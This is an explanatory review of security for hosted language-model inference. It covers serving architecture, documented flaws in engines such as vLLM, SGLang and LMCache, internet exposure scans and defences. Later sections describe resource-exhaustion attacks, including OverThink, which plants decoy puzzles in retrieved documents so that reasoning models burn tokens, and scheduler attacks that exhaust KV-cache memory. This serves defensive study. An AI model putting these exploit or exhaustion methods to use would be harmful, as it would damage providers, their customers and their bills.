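# Security of hosted machine-learning inference: attacks on model servers, outages and dependence on physical infrastructure

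## What does a hosted model depend on to answer a request?

Training produces a machine-learning model, and inference is the running of the trained model to produce an answer. In hosted inference, a company, the provider, runs the model on servers it owns or rents. Customers send requests over a network, mostly from applications they have built on the model. Most users of large language models access them this way. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 security studies, attributes this to the chips, data and engineering that such models need and few organisations have.

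A customer of a hosted model therefore depends on many systems that other people run. An attacker can target any of them, and any of them can also fail without an attack.

### The path of a request

When an application asks a hosted model to summarise a contract, it first builds a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, the contract and perhaps documents from elsewhere. It has only a name for the provider's server, so it looks up the numeric address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. If the lookup fails, the application cannot reach the model, even if every chip is running normally.

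The address normally leads to the provider's network edge, a layer of machines near the users that accepts the encrypted connection, filters out crude floods of traffic and passes the rest inward. A gateway behind the edge checks the customer's key, enforces a rate limit (a cap on how much each customer may send in a given time), applies content rules and counts tokens for billing. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. Zhou and colleagues point out that customers cannot see past this gateway, so they cannot tell which model the provider ran or check the token count. Some customers are further removed because they buy access from a reseller that relays their traffic.

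A popular model runs in many identical copies, and a router picks one for each request. Ubicloud, a cloud company that hosts models whose weights anyone can download, spreads its traffic over several copies and runs health checks on them. According to Gordic's *Inside vLLM*, the widely used program vLLM chose between copies with a simple rule in August 2025. It multiplied each copy's number of waiting requests by four, added the number in progress, and sent the new request to the copy with the lowest total.

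Each copy consists of an inference engine and the chips it runs on. The engine is software that loads the model's weights (its learned numbers) and schedules requests on the chips. vLLM and SGLang are open-source engines. The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar processors that perform many multiplications at once.

In Gordic's account, vLLM splits the prompt into tokens, gives the request an identifier and puts it in a waiting queue. The engine then runs a loop, and on each pass it selects the requests to work on, runs the model once and adds the new tokens to the answers in progress. A request leaves the loop when the model produces an end marker, the answer reaches its length limit, or a stop phrase chosen by the customer appears. The tokens return through the gateway and the edge. If streaming is on, they go out as the model produces them, which is why a chatbot's answer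 appears gradually.

### Prefill, decode and batching

The engine handles each request in two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. For each token it computes intermediate results, called keys and values, and stores them in the KV cache in the chips' memory, because the model needs them again for every later token. In decode, the engine writes the answer one token at a time. Each new token requires little arithmetic, but the engine has to run the model again and reread the weights and that request's KV cache, so it spends most of this phase waiting for memory.

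Reading an entire model to produce one token for one user would waste most of an expensive machine's capacity. Engines therefore process requests from many users together, which is called batching, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, an analysis from May 2026 by a research group that tracks computing for AI, has a worked example. The model is Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion weights, and the machine is a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips. At half a byte per weight the model takes up 500 gigabytes, and the rack can read all of it in about 0.87 milliseconds. A user with an 8,000-token prompt adds a KV cache of about 265 mebibytes, which the chips must also read at every step. For a single user, then, the rack would move more than 500 gigabytes to produce one token. For 870 users it would move about 740 gigabytes and produce 870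 tokens, or less than one gigabyte each. (The example assumes that every step reads all the weights. Kimi K2.6 uses only part of them for any one token, so the assumption fits a busy rack better than an idle one.)

The gain from adding users stops at around 870, when arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and further users only slow everyone down. With 25,000-token prompts, Epoch AI puts the limit at about 130 users. These figures are theoretical and assume ideal hardware. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 measured runs, the estimated output of the rack fell by more than a third, to 400,000 tokens per second. Even at that lower output, a provider still makes money on such a machine by filling it with requests from many unrelated users.

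Early inference engines processed requests in batches and admitted no new ones until the slowest request in the batch had finished. A system named Orca introduced continuous batching, in which a finished request leaves after any token step and a waiting one takes its place (*GAUSS*, 2026). This keeps the machine full, and the mix of users sharing it changes many times a second.

Users who share a machine in this way affect one another, mainly through memory and long prompts. vLLM allocates KV-cache memory in blocks of 16 tokens from a common pool. A request's share grows as the model writes, and an answer's length can't be known in advance. When the pool runs out, according to Gordic, the engine either leaves a request waiting or evicts one of lower priority, whose cache it must later rebuild. A long prompt can also saturate a GPU during prefill, as *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based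 Sparse KV Storage* (2026) notes, which stalls other users' answers partway through. Engines reduce this problem with chunked prefill, which splits the long prompt into pieces and processes each piece alongside the decode work of other requests. The conflict remains, and *Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026), a scheduling paper, describes it as a choice between starting new requests promptly and keeping running answers smooth.

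On one commercial inference platform, overload mainly delayed the start of an answer. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, analysed every request to the platform from April 2025 to April 2026, a total of 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users to 9,174 models. When a copy of a model became overloaded, the wait for the first token rose sharply, especially for long prompts. The time to generate the rest of the answer depended mostly on its length and hardly at all on the load.

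Requests to a model server vary widely in the work they require, whereas page views on an ordinary web server each take about the same amount. In the same data, prompts ranged from roughly 100 to 100,000 tokens and answers mostly from 10 to 1,000. The average request over the year had about 5,800 tokens in and 410 out. Two customers who each send ten requests a minute can therefore differ a thousandfold in how much text the model has to read, and a rate limit that counts only requests doesn't account for that difference.

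Many prompts begin with the same text as an earlier prompt, typically because a conversation has gained one more turn. With prefix caching, an engine that still holds the KV cache for that text can skip most of the prefill. This complicates routing, because prefix caching works best when a user's requests keep returning to the same copy of the model, while load balancing spreads them out. The router on the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied balanced the two by shortlisting the least busy copies and then choosing the one with the most reusable cache. In busy hours it still scattered heavy users' requests across many copies, so the same cached text took up memory in several places.

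### Servers, zones and regions

A server commonly holds eight GPUs. A large model does not fit in the memory of one GPU, so the engine splits the weights over several, and all of them must finish their part before the next token can appear. If one GPU fails, that copy of the model stops. The GPUs that hold one copy therefore form a failure domain, a set of components that all stop working when one of them fails. Some copies also depend on each other. For models made up of many specialised sub-networks, vLLM runs several copies in lockstep, and Gordic describes how a copy with no requests performs dummy steps so that the busy ones do not get stuck.

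Small failure domains sit inside larger ones. The servers in a rack share power feeds and coolant, and the racks in a building share its grid connection, cooling plant and network lines. Cloud companies group their sites into availability zones. Each zone has one or more sites and its own power, and the zones in one geographic area form a region. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation page *Resilience in Amazon Route 53* describes a region's zones as physically separate and connected by fast, redundant links. According to TechChannel's *Understanding Availability Zones*, AWS has 123 zones in 39 regions.

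Kubernetes' *Failure Domains*, the manual for a tool that manages groups of servers on AWS, equates a failure domain with an availability zone. That definition is reasonable for a fire or a blown transformer, but it doesn't cover a faulty software release that reaches every zone at once, or the loss of a login service that all the zones share.

All of this depends on utilities that the provider often does not own. Electricity comes from the grid through a substation and transformers, with batteries and usually generators on site in case the grid fails. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat. Air or liquid carries the heat away from the chips, and many sites evaporate water to expel it. If the cooling fails, the site must soon switch off its chips, even if it still has power. Fibre-optic cables carry requests in and tokens out.

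Availability is the fraction of time, or of requests, for which a service works. The two measures can differ because an hour's outage on a weekday afternoon loses far more requests than an hour's outage at night. A service that depends on several systems is also less available than any one of them. Suppose that a request needs seven systems (DNS, edge, gateway, router, engine, chips and power), that each works 99.9% of the time, and that they fail independently. All seven then work at once about 99.3% of the time (0.999⁷), so the service is down for about 61 hours a year, compared with about nine for a single system.

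### The control plane and spare chips

The machines that handle requests depend on other machines to set them up. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* takes its terms from network routers, where the data plane forwards packets and the control plane creates and distributes the forwarding rules. For a hosted model, the data plane is everything that handles a request. The control plane consists of the systems that configure and restart the servers, start new copies of the model, register them with the request router and remove failed copies.

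A running server and the system for replacing it can fail separately. BTW Media's *The region customers can leave but not always escape* describes a case in which the server keeps working while the replacement system is down. Customers may notice nothing until something else breaks, and then the provider cannot repair it. AWS's *Reducing control plane dependencies in us-east-1* therefore recommends static stability, the company's term for keeping spare capacity running beforehand so that recovery requires as few changes as possible.

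This advice is cheap to follow for an ordinary web server, which runs on general-purpose computers that cloud companies hold in bulk. But a spare copy of a large model ties up a set of chips that are in very high demand. Starting a copy only when needed is slow, because the engine must load hundreds of gigabytes of weights, do a trial run to see how much memory is left for the KV cache, and prepare the chips before it can take its first request. It also works only if enough chips are free.

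A hosted model needs available chips to answer a request, and spare chips were scarce for most of 2026. Epoch AI estimated that the world's inference capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while its rough proxies for demand were growing about tenfold. It also cited Anthropic's cuts to customers' quotas at peak hours as a sign of shortage. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures from the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, buyers had locked almost all new chips into contracts of up to five years, leaving few to rent for shorter periods.

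The market loosened in the autumn. According to the same report, rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips fell 10% in November, the first monthly drop on record for most contracts. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Grok models, replied that only small clusters had become cheaper, mainly those below 5,000 GPUs, and that rents for large clusters with fast links were still climbing. SpaceX also rents out chips, which gives Musk a reason to say this, but it was looking for chips to run Grok at the time, and he would consider only GB300s that were already powered up. Providers caught in an outage similarly need chips that are already running. In early December, a buyer could order 20,000 GB300 chips for February 2027, which may well ease the shortage next year but can't help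 a service that is down today.

### What attackers want and where they stand

An attack on hosted inference can damage secrecy, correctness or availability. The secrets include the model's weights and the customers' prompts and answers, which may hold contracts, medical notes or source code. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without paying the provider and without the provider's safeguards, whereas a stolen copy of a web server's program is worth little without its data and users. A report on the security of model weights by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, a US research institute, lists 38 distinct ways of attacking them, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

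Correctness means that the answer came from the model the customer is paying for, and that the provider ran it as promised and counted the tokens accurately. Availability here also includes cost, since an attacker who cannot stop a service may still be able to make it too expensive to run.

What an attacker can do depends on their access. Paying customers have the least, and anyone with a credit card can become one; they can send any text they like and study the output. A fellow tenant is a customer who targets other users of the same chips. A network observer, such as an internet provider or someone on the same wireless network, can measure the size and timing of encrypted traffic. Suppliers of model files provide the weights, and sometimes program code, that others load onto their servers. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to deployed models, describes the insider as someone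 at the cloud company or the developer with privileged access, who can read sensitive data or change the configuration and even the model itself. Finally, some attackers can physically reach the machines, power lines or cables, with tools or weapons. Such attacks are plausible enough that RAND, in its summary of the report on weights, gives a range of attacks from simple tricks played on staff to a military takeover.

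| Position | Secrecy | Correctness | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying customer | Deduces parts of the model from its answers | Alters answers after breaking into the server | Sends requests that are very costly to serve |
| Fellow tenant | Infers others' prompts from response times | – | Slows the machine for its other users |
| Network observer | Infers topics from packet sizes and timing | – | – |
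| Supplier of model files | Hides code that steals data | Plants faults or hidden behaviour in the weights | Hides code that disables the server |
| Insider | Copies weights, reads prompts | Swaps or reconfigures the model | Shuts servers down |
| Physical access or weapons | Steals or taps hardware | Tampers with hardware | Destroys power, cooling, buildings or cables |

Zhou and colleagues classify attackers somewhat differently. They put the fellow tenant and the network observer into one class, and they treat the provider itself as a possible adversary that might secretly serve a cheaper model or overstate the bill. They also include people who are not customers but who write a web page or e-mail that an application later feeds to its model. Such a person can hijack the application's task or drive up its costs. They omit physical attacks because they exclude hardware security that is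 not specific to serving models.

Researchers have studied this subject unevenly. Of the 120 studies in the review, 44.2% deal with whether the model behaves as its makers intend, including tricks that get it to ignore its rules. Studies of the service's honesty, its availability and cost, and its accountability together make up 13.3%. The true imbalance is probably larger, because the review only sampled the literature on model behaviour but tried to collect everything on the neglected topics.

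The table lists the positions attackers start from, but they can move from one to another. For example, a paying customer who exploits a flaw in the inference engine to run their own code on the server gains much of an insider's access.

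## How can an attacker take over a model server?

To take over a model server, an attacker has to make it run code of their choosing, which is called remote code execution. An inference engine holds the weights and the users' prompts in memory, and it often has credentials for storage and other internal systems. Code that runs with the engine's privileges can reach all of these.

When researchers make a flaw public, they register it in a shared catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), usually with a severity score out of 10. The score rates how easy the flaw is to exploit and how much harm that could do. A high score does not mean that anyone has exploited the flaw. Almost all the public evidence concerns open-source engines, because outsiders can read their code.

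### Messages that run as code

When two programs exchange data, the sender converts it into a string of bytes (serialisation) and the receiver rebuilds it (deserialisation). Python, the main language of inference engines, has a built-in format for this called pickle. Besides data, a pickle can contain instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call any function on the receiving machine. A program that unpacks a pickle from an untrusted source may therefore run an attacker's code.

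Engines constantly exchange internal messages because the GPUs that share a model must coordinate for every token. In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack accepted pickles over ZeroMQ, a fast messaging library, without a login. Assessors disagreed about the severity of this flaw, scoring it 6.3 and 9.3 (The Hacker News, 2025). Meta replaced pickle with JSON, a text format that holds only data. Oligo then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server, and named the pattern ShadowMQ.

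Oligo calls the vLLM flaw critical, but the developers' description, which the Open Source Vulnerabilities (OSV) database reproduces in *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), is much narrower. The flaw affected only vLLM's old engine, which had been off by default since version 0.8.0, and only when an operator split one model over several servers. The vulnerable servers opened connections to a primary server, so an attacker first had to control the primary or divert traffic on the local network. The flaw therefore mainly let an attacker spread from one compromised server to the rest of the group. The developers decided not to repair the old engine and told users to keep such servers on a secure network.

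SGLang's problems lasted longer. Oligo judged its early fixes incomplete, and on 30 July 2026 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, published six more flaws in SGLang. In one, SGLang checked incoming pickles against an incomplete list of forbidden functions. In another, the code that loads a model's weights could fall back to unpacking them as a pickle. Three of the six exposed secrets without code execution. One revealed the server's access keys under a certain configuration, another let an attacker read files on the server and reach internal services by sending an image link, and a third let a remote attacker copy the weights if the operator had set no keys. Most of the six required no login. No patch existed at publication, and CERT/CC had been unable to coordinate with the maintainers. The maintainers had begun to replace pickle with msgpack, a data-only format,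 but SGLang still used pickle between its processes by default.

The same combination of ZeroMQ and pickle turned up in October 2026 in LMCache, an add-on that lets several vLLM servers share stored KV caches. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), the cache server unpacked parts of a message before checking the message's type. By default, the server accepts connections only from its own machine. Operators who want several machines to share a cache have to open it to the network, and the project's example configuration opened it on every network interface. In the official container images, the server also ran as root, which has full control of the system inside the container.

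### Model files that run as code

A chat model takes a conversation in a fixed layout, with markers between the speakers' turns. The model's makers supply this layout as a template inside the model file, and the engine fills it in with each user's text. Many templates use Jinja2, a small language with loops and conditions. A Jinja2 template can also run Python code unless the program that renders it confines it to a sandbox.

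SGLang had no such sandbox in its reranking function, which sorts documents by their relevance to a query. CERT/CC's note on the flaw, CVE-2026-5760, describes how an attacker could hide Python code in a template and publish the model file. The server would run the code only after an operator downloaded and loaded the file and a request reached the reranking function. Loading strangers' model files is routine in this field, and an innocent user can send the request that triggers the code, which helps justify a score of 9.8 that otherwise looks high for a flaw with these conditions. According to The Hacker News, the same kind of flaw had already appeared in the package llama_cpp_python in 2024 and in vLLM in 2025.

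A smaller vulnerability in vLLM, CVE-2026-41523, could let a malicious model run code on servers that ran Python in optimised mode. A model's files determine which activation function (a simple mathematical step between layers) the engine loads, and vLLM guarded this loading step with an "assert" statement. Python treats assertions as debugging aids and skips them in optimised mode, so the safeguard worked in ordinary tests but not on those servers. Version 0.22.0 fixed the flaw, according to NVD, the US National Vulnerability Database.

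A malformed file can also do damage without containing any code. In May 2026 the company Cyera disclosed a flaw in Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. The flaw had a severity score of 9.1 out of 10. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) describes how a remote attacker could use a malformed file to exploit Ollama's model-file loader and read parts of the server's memory, including access keys and other users' conversations.

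### Images, videos and links

Many models accept pictures and video, which the engine has to decode first. Decoders are often written in languages that let a faulty program write beyond the memory reserved for it. Operating systems defend against this by placing a program's data at random addresses, so an attacker who can corrupt memory doesn't know where that data is.

CVE-2026-22778, a vulnerability in vLLM, let attackers get around memory address randomisation. When vLLM received an invalid image, it returned an error message containing a memory address. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, this reduced the attacker's search from 4 billion guesses to about eight. The attacker could then send a link to a video that overflowed a buffer in the JPEG 2000 decoder, part of the libraries vLLM relies on. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* traces the overflow to a separate flaw in that decoder,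 CVE-2025-9951, so only the address leak came from vLLM's own code.

The attack required a server running a video model. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) notes that a default vLLM installation has no login and that the attack was feasible even with an access key set. vLLM's *Security*, the project's own guide, states that the key protects only addresses that begin with one particular prefix, which is likely why the attack was still possible. Other addresses on the same server work without the key, including one that runs the model and one that pauses it for all users.

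Links are a risk even when the decoder is sound, because the engine fetches whatever they point to. In an attack called server-side request forgery, an outsider can submit a link to an internal address and use the model server to probe machines they can't reach directly from the internet. The engine LMDeploy was vulnerable to this until version 0.12.3 because it fetched image links without checking where they led (CVE-2026-33626).

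| Flaw | Affected versions | Score | Fix | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, pickles between servers (CVE-2025-30165) | 0.5.2 to before 0.10.0, old engine only | 8.0 | Use the newer engine | OSV |
| LMCache, pickles to the cache server (CVE-2026-105192) | 0.3.9 to before 0.5.6 | 9.8 | 0.5.6 | OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) |
| SGLang, template in a model file (CVE-2026-5760) | Before 0.5.11 | 9.8 | 0.5.11, with a sandbox | Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* |
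| vLLM, video decoder (CVE-2026-22778) | 0.8.3 to before 0.14.1 | 9.8 | 0.14.1 | NVD |

### Why the same flaws recur

Much of ShadowMQ comes from copied code, which isn't repaired when the original project fixes the flaw. SGLang's developers noted at the top of their vulnerable file that they had adapted it from vLLM, and Modular had borrowed from both projects. According to Oligo, open-source AI projects compete on speed and take fast components from one another, usually without a security review.

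Copying is only part of the explanation, because engine developers also assume that the channels between an engine's parts will run on a private network where every machine is trustworthy. The vLLM guide states that all communication between servers is insecure by default. It also warns that the messaging component of PyTorch, the machine-learning library vLLM is built on, omits authorisation for performance reasons, sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere. By default, part of that component listens on every network interface, even when vLLM runs on a single machine. The design is defensible as long as the network is private. But an operator can make that assumption false with a single setting, as with LMCache, and anyone who gets onto the network another way meets no further barrier.

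Loading a downloaded model can run code, because the download may contain pickled weights, a template in a programming language and settings that decide which code the engine loads. Operators tend to think of a model as data, like a photograph or a spreadsheet, so someone who would never run an unknown program may load an unknown model without hesitation.

### How many servers are open to the internet

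Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) made one of the larger counts of publicly reachable services in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*. They searched FOFA, an index of machines on the internet, for 15 common programs and had found 320,102 services by 20 April 2025. This total needs caution because it includes chat interfaces and 24,531 Jupyter notebooks, which are general programming tools, and because 6,206 of the services shared one domain name and two internet addresses. Ollama accounted for 155,423 of the services and vLLM for only 6,077.

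A reachable server may still require credentials, so Hou and colleagues sent requests without any to a random sample of each program's servers. Of 384 Ollama servers, 309 answered (80%), but only 10 of 362 vLLM servers did (under 3%). At those rates, about 125,000 reachable Ollama servers and fewer than 200 vLLM servers would answer requests without credentials. The tests covered only the public interfaces, not the internal channels affected by ShadowMQ. For those channels, Oligo reports thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, but it could tie only some of them to inference servers.

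SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, tracked Ollama for 293 days and recorded 175,108 distinct machines in 130 countries. These were never all online at once. More than a third were seen only once, while 13% accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so each of these owners, or whoever packaged the software for them, had opened it to outside connections. Cyera's estimate of roughly 300,000 exposed Ollama servers, which NewMaxx quotes, is well above the counts from both scans.

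Gateways, which hold the keys to many models, are little better protected. *Off Guard* (Shriki, September 2026) reported a scan of about 3,000 public installations of LiteLLM, the most popular open-source gateway. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login, so an attacker could take them over without exploiting an unusual flaw.

### What attackers have done so far

The LMDeploy link flaw is the case with the best timing data. The security company Sysdig set up a honeypot, a decoy server that records attacks, with a vulnerable copy of LMDeploy. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that the first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the flaw appeared on the main advisory page of the code-hosting site GitHub. But the developers had published the details on their own project's page three days earlier, about three and a half days before the attack. Sysdig leaves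 out the earlier date because few people monitor individual projects' pages.

The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes. They tried to obtain cloud credentials through the image loader, looked for databases on the server and tested whether it could contact outside systems. They also tried a command that would have cut the link between LMDeploy's prefill and decode servers. No public exploit code existed, so Sysdig concludes that the advisory's text was enough to work from. Sysdig adds that language models now speed up turning an advisory into an exploit. This is plausible, but nothing in the recorded session shows that the attacker used one. The evidence comes from one attacker on one decoy, so it doesn't show how quickly attacks usually come.

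There is little evidence of attacks using the other engine flaws. The official record for vLLM's decoder flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), lists its exploitation as "none", an assessment made the day after publication. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rated the SGLang template flaw "proof of concept" 34 minutes after it became public (GCVE, 2026). Both assessments were too early to rule out later attacks. Wiz found no entry for the template flaw in CISA's catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited.

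Attackers have more often targeted the software around the engines. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that decoys run by the security company Wiz recorded credential theft, cryptocurrency mining and command execution on LiteLLM gateways and on servers that connect models to outside tools. Microsoft's researchers also described intruders who used two LiteLLM flaws to install mining software and steal access keys, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *LiteLLM Gateway Flaws Let Attackers Deploy XMRig on AI Infrastructure*. Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026) reports that in November CISA's catalogue included a flaw in MONAI Label, a medical-image labelling tool, that let anyone write files to the server without logging in. The documented intruders mostly wanted computing power and credentials, which any GPU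 server offers, and none of these reports describes the theft of a valuable model.

### Large providers' private systems

These findings only partly apply to companies that run their own models at scale. The internet scans mostly counted small installations, many of them on home or office connections, and don't show how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google configure their servers. According to Oligo, SGLang's project page names xAI, LinkedIn, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and AWS among the software's adopters. Large companies therefore use SGLang somewhere, but the list doesn't show whether any of them ran it in a vulnerable configuration.

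A company's exposure depends more on the type of flaw than on the company's size. If a provider puts its engines behind a gateway on a private network, outsiders can't send them a pickle directly, though an intruder who captured one server could still use a pickle flaw to reach the others. Template flaws are a serious risk for a company that hosts models uploaded by customers, but a minor one for a company that loads only its own. Decoder flaws are the hardest to avoid, because images are a legitimate part of customers' requests and the gateway is supposed to pass them on. Outsiders mostly can't check whether a private engine has such a flaw.

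### Defences

The most effective measure is to keep engines off the public internet. The vLLM guide recommends a firewall that blocks all incoming connections except those to the port that receives requests, and a proxy that forwards only requests for approved functions. This setup would have shielded LMCache's cache server and vLLM's internal channels from outsiders. A company that sells access to a model must accept requests from strangers, but it needs to expose only its gateway.

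The next step is to require authentication on internal channels as well as the public interface. Nvidia fixed TensorRT-LLM by adding to each message a code that only a holder of a secret key can compute, so the receiver can reject forged messages before unpacking them. A key on the public interface gives weaker protection because vLLM's key does not cover everything and an attacker can get a key by signing up as a customer.

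Data formats that can't carry code remove this danger. Modular switched to msgpack, so the receiver rebuilds only numbers and text and has no instructions to run. Blocking known dangerous functions, as SGLang did, is a poor substitute because an attacker can use any that the list omits. Operators should load model files only from sources they trust, prefer weight formats that can't contain code, and render templates in a sandbox.

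Isolation limits the damage an attacker can do through any remaining flaw. An operator can decode images and video in a separate process that has no access to the weights, credentials or network, so an attacker who exploits an overflow there gains very little. The workers that run the model need only ordinary privileges, whereas LMCache's containers ran as root.

Limits on outbound traffic make a captured server less useful to an attacker. Sysdig advises that an inference server should be able to contact only its model storage and its logging system. That limit would have blocked the LMDeploy attacker's test of contact with the outside world, but not the probes of the server's own ports, because that traffic never leaves the machine. For this kind of flaw, Sysdig rates one AWS setting above all others. It requires a session token for requests to the internal address from which cloud machines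 fetch temporary credentials, and an attacker using a simple link-fetching flaw can't obtain that token. vLLM also lets operators list the websites from which it may load media.

Fast patching comes last in this order because it depends on a patch being available. LMCache had none on the day of disclosure, and a fixed version followed within about nine days, so an operator who relied on updates alone would have been exposed until then. Where fixes do exist, Sysdig's timing suggests that a monthly update cycle is too slow. Operators who update routinely can still get a fix before the flaw becomes public. Ollama's developers released the fix for their file loader on 25 February 2026, ten weeks before Cyera published the flaw. The update mattered most for vLLM's decoder flaw, because Red Hat found no workaround practical enough to recommend to its customers.

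## How can requests exhaust a server or run up its owner's bill?

An attacker can disable a model server just by sending it requests, without exploiting a software flaw. A twenty-token prompt can keep a model generating text for minutes, and it costs the sender a few cents, or nothing if they use a free account or someone else's key. A denial-of-service attack uses up a service's capacity and so shuts out its other users. If the service has enough chips to absorb the work, its users notice little, but whoever pays for the computing gets a much larger bill.

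### How much memory a long request takes

The resource that such requests exhaust most easily is memory for the KV cache. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, give a formula for the size of the cache, which for one token comes to:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value that each layer stores. Key-value heads are parallel units within a layer, each with its own keys and values, and the head size is how many numbers each key or value contains. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, has 80 layers and 8 such heads of size 128, and usually stores each number in 2 bytes. One token, a few letters of text, therefore takes up 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about a third of a megabyte. A request that fills the model's whole context of 131,072 tokens takes up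 about 43 gigabytes.

Suppose this model runs on eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the engine may use 90% of that memory. The weights occupy 140 gigabytes, which leaves at most 436 gigabytes for the cache, enough for ten full-length requests. The average request that Nixon and colleagues recorded, about 6,200 tokens of input and output, would need 2 gigabytes, so ten long requests can displace more than 200 average ones. The chips also reread the cache at every decode step, so they move as much data to produce ten tokens for the long requests as they would to produce 200 for the average ones.

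An attacker can fill this memory immediately with long prompts, but has to send and pay for every token in them. A short prompt that produces a very long answer fills the memory more slowly but takes less effort, and most research has concentrated on finding such prompts.

### From sponge examples to overthinking

In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, inputs designed to use as much energy and time as possible. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* gives two reasons they work. First, two inputs of the same size can require very different amounts of computation. Second, many of a network's units output zero for a typical input, and some hardware saves energy by skipping those zeros. An input that activates more units reduces this saving.

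According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), sponge examples raised energy use and response time about thirtyfold on language models whose internals the attackers could inspect. One input also raised a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. Attackers who can't inspect the model have to evolve their inputs by trial and error. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) notes that this can take prohibitively long, partly because the target responds more slowly as the inputs become more effective.

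*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made the search much cheaper for chat models. Its program generates 20-token prompts, measures only the length of each answer, and uses those lengths to choose the next prompts. The researchers tested it on eight models through a commercial service. After a search that used about 10,000 tokens per model, it got four of them to produce answers of 4,096 tokens, the limit the researchers had set. The search cost two cents for DeepSeek R1 and ten cents for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Prompts found for one model seldom worked on another unless both had been fine-tuned on the same data.

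In *ThinkTrap*, Li and colleagues cut private servers to 1% of their capacity, though the abstract can give the impression that the attack did this to commercial services. They sent commercial services only enough prompts to measure the answers. One of the private servers had four consumer graphics cards and ran a small model with 8 billion weights. At ten prompts a minute, it ran out of memory after about 80 prompts. It also used a general-purpose library instead of an engine built for many users, so the result is weak evidence of how the attack would affect a large provider.

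Another attack doesn't require the attacker to be a customer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and providers often hide this text but charge for it as output. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted decoy puzzles in documents that an application retrieves to answer a user's question. The model solved the puzzle in its hidden reasoning and then usually answered the question correctly, so the user had no reason to suspect anything. The abstract reports that reasoning grew 13-fold and 46-fold on two sets of factual questions and 12-fold on a set that requires several steps. For coding agents that read a poisoned file, the abstract gives a maximum of 17-fold and the main text 12.7-fold.

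Puzzles that people find hard are not necessarily the best decoys. Three older reasoning models used an average of 21,000 tokens on a Sudoku but fewer than 9,000 on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suspect that models reason longest when they can check each small step and go back if it fails.

In one of the researchers' examples, answering a question about Mars took 384 tokens with a clean document and 10,624 with a poisoned one. At the highest price they quote, $270 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro, the answer's cost would rise from 10 cents to $2.87. A company that sells a chatbot for a flat monthly fee would have to pay the difference itself. The researchers tested live commercial models, using copies of documents they had poisoned themselves. They showed that the attack raises bills but didn't test whether it could bring a service down.

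### Attacks on the scheduler and the cache

Long answers do much less harm to other customers when the engine uses continuous batching, because shorter requests can start and finish while the long ones are still running. Wang and colleagues ran one such engine, vLLM, on a single GPU and sent it traffic in which half to three quarters of requests were malicious and provoked very long answers. Ordinary users waited at most 5.7% longer for their first token, and later tokens arrived about 7% more slowly.

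This protection lasts only while the engine has memory to spare, and Wang and colleagues designed an attack, Fill and Squeeze, to use it up. The attacker first fills the KV cache with long answers. vLLM admits requests in order of arrival, so a request that doesn't fit holds up all those behind it, even ones small enough to fit. The attacker then sends small requests that push the engine just past its limit, so it has to evict a running request and recompute that request's cache later. The work of recomputing grows roughly with the square of the evicted request's length, while the attacker pays only for the few tokens that triggered it. Outsiders can't see how full the memory is, but they can estimate it from the pauses between tokens in their own answers, which lengthen as the cache fills.

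The average wait for a first token rose from 0.15 to 11 seconds on one model and from 0.13 to 98 seconds on another, and each run cost the attacker less than a dollar. Older attacks did more harm in these tests than the paper's abstract suggests. One, ExtendAttack, raised the average wait above ten seconds on two of the three models without knowledge of the scheduler.

Wang and colleagues used vLLM's default settings, which don't limit any one customer's share of memory. When they spread the model over eight GPUs without strengthening the attack, the extra memory neutralised it. An attacker could respond by sending more, but this would cost more. The attack was up to 40% cheaper in busy hours, when honest users had already filled much of the cache.

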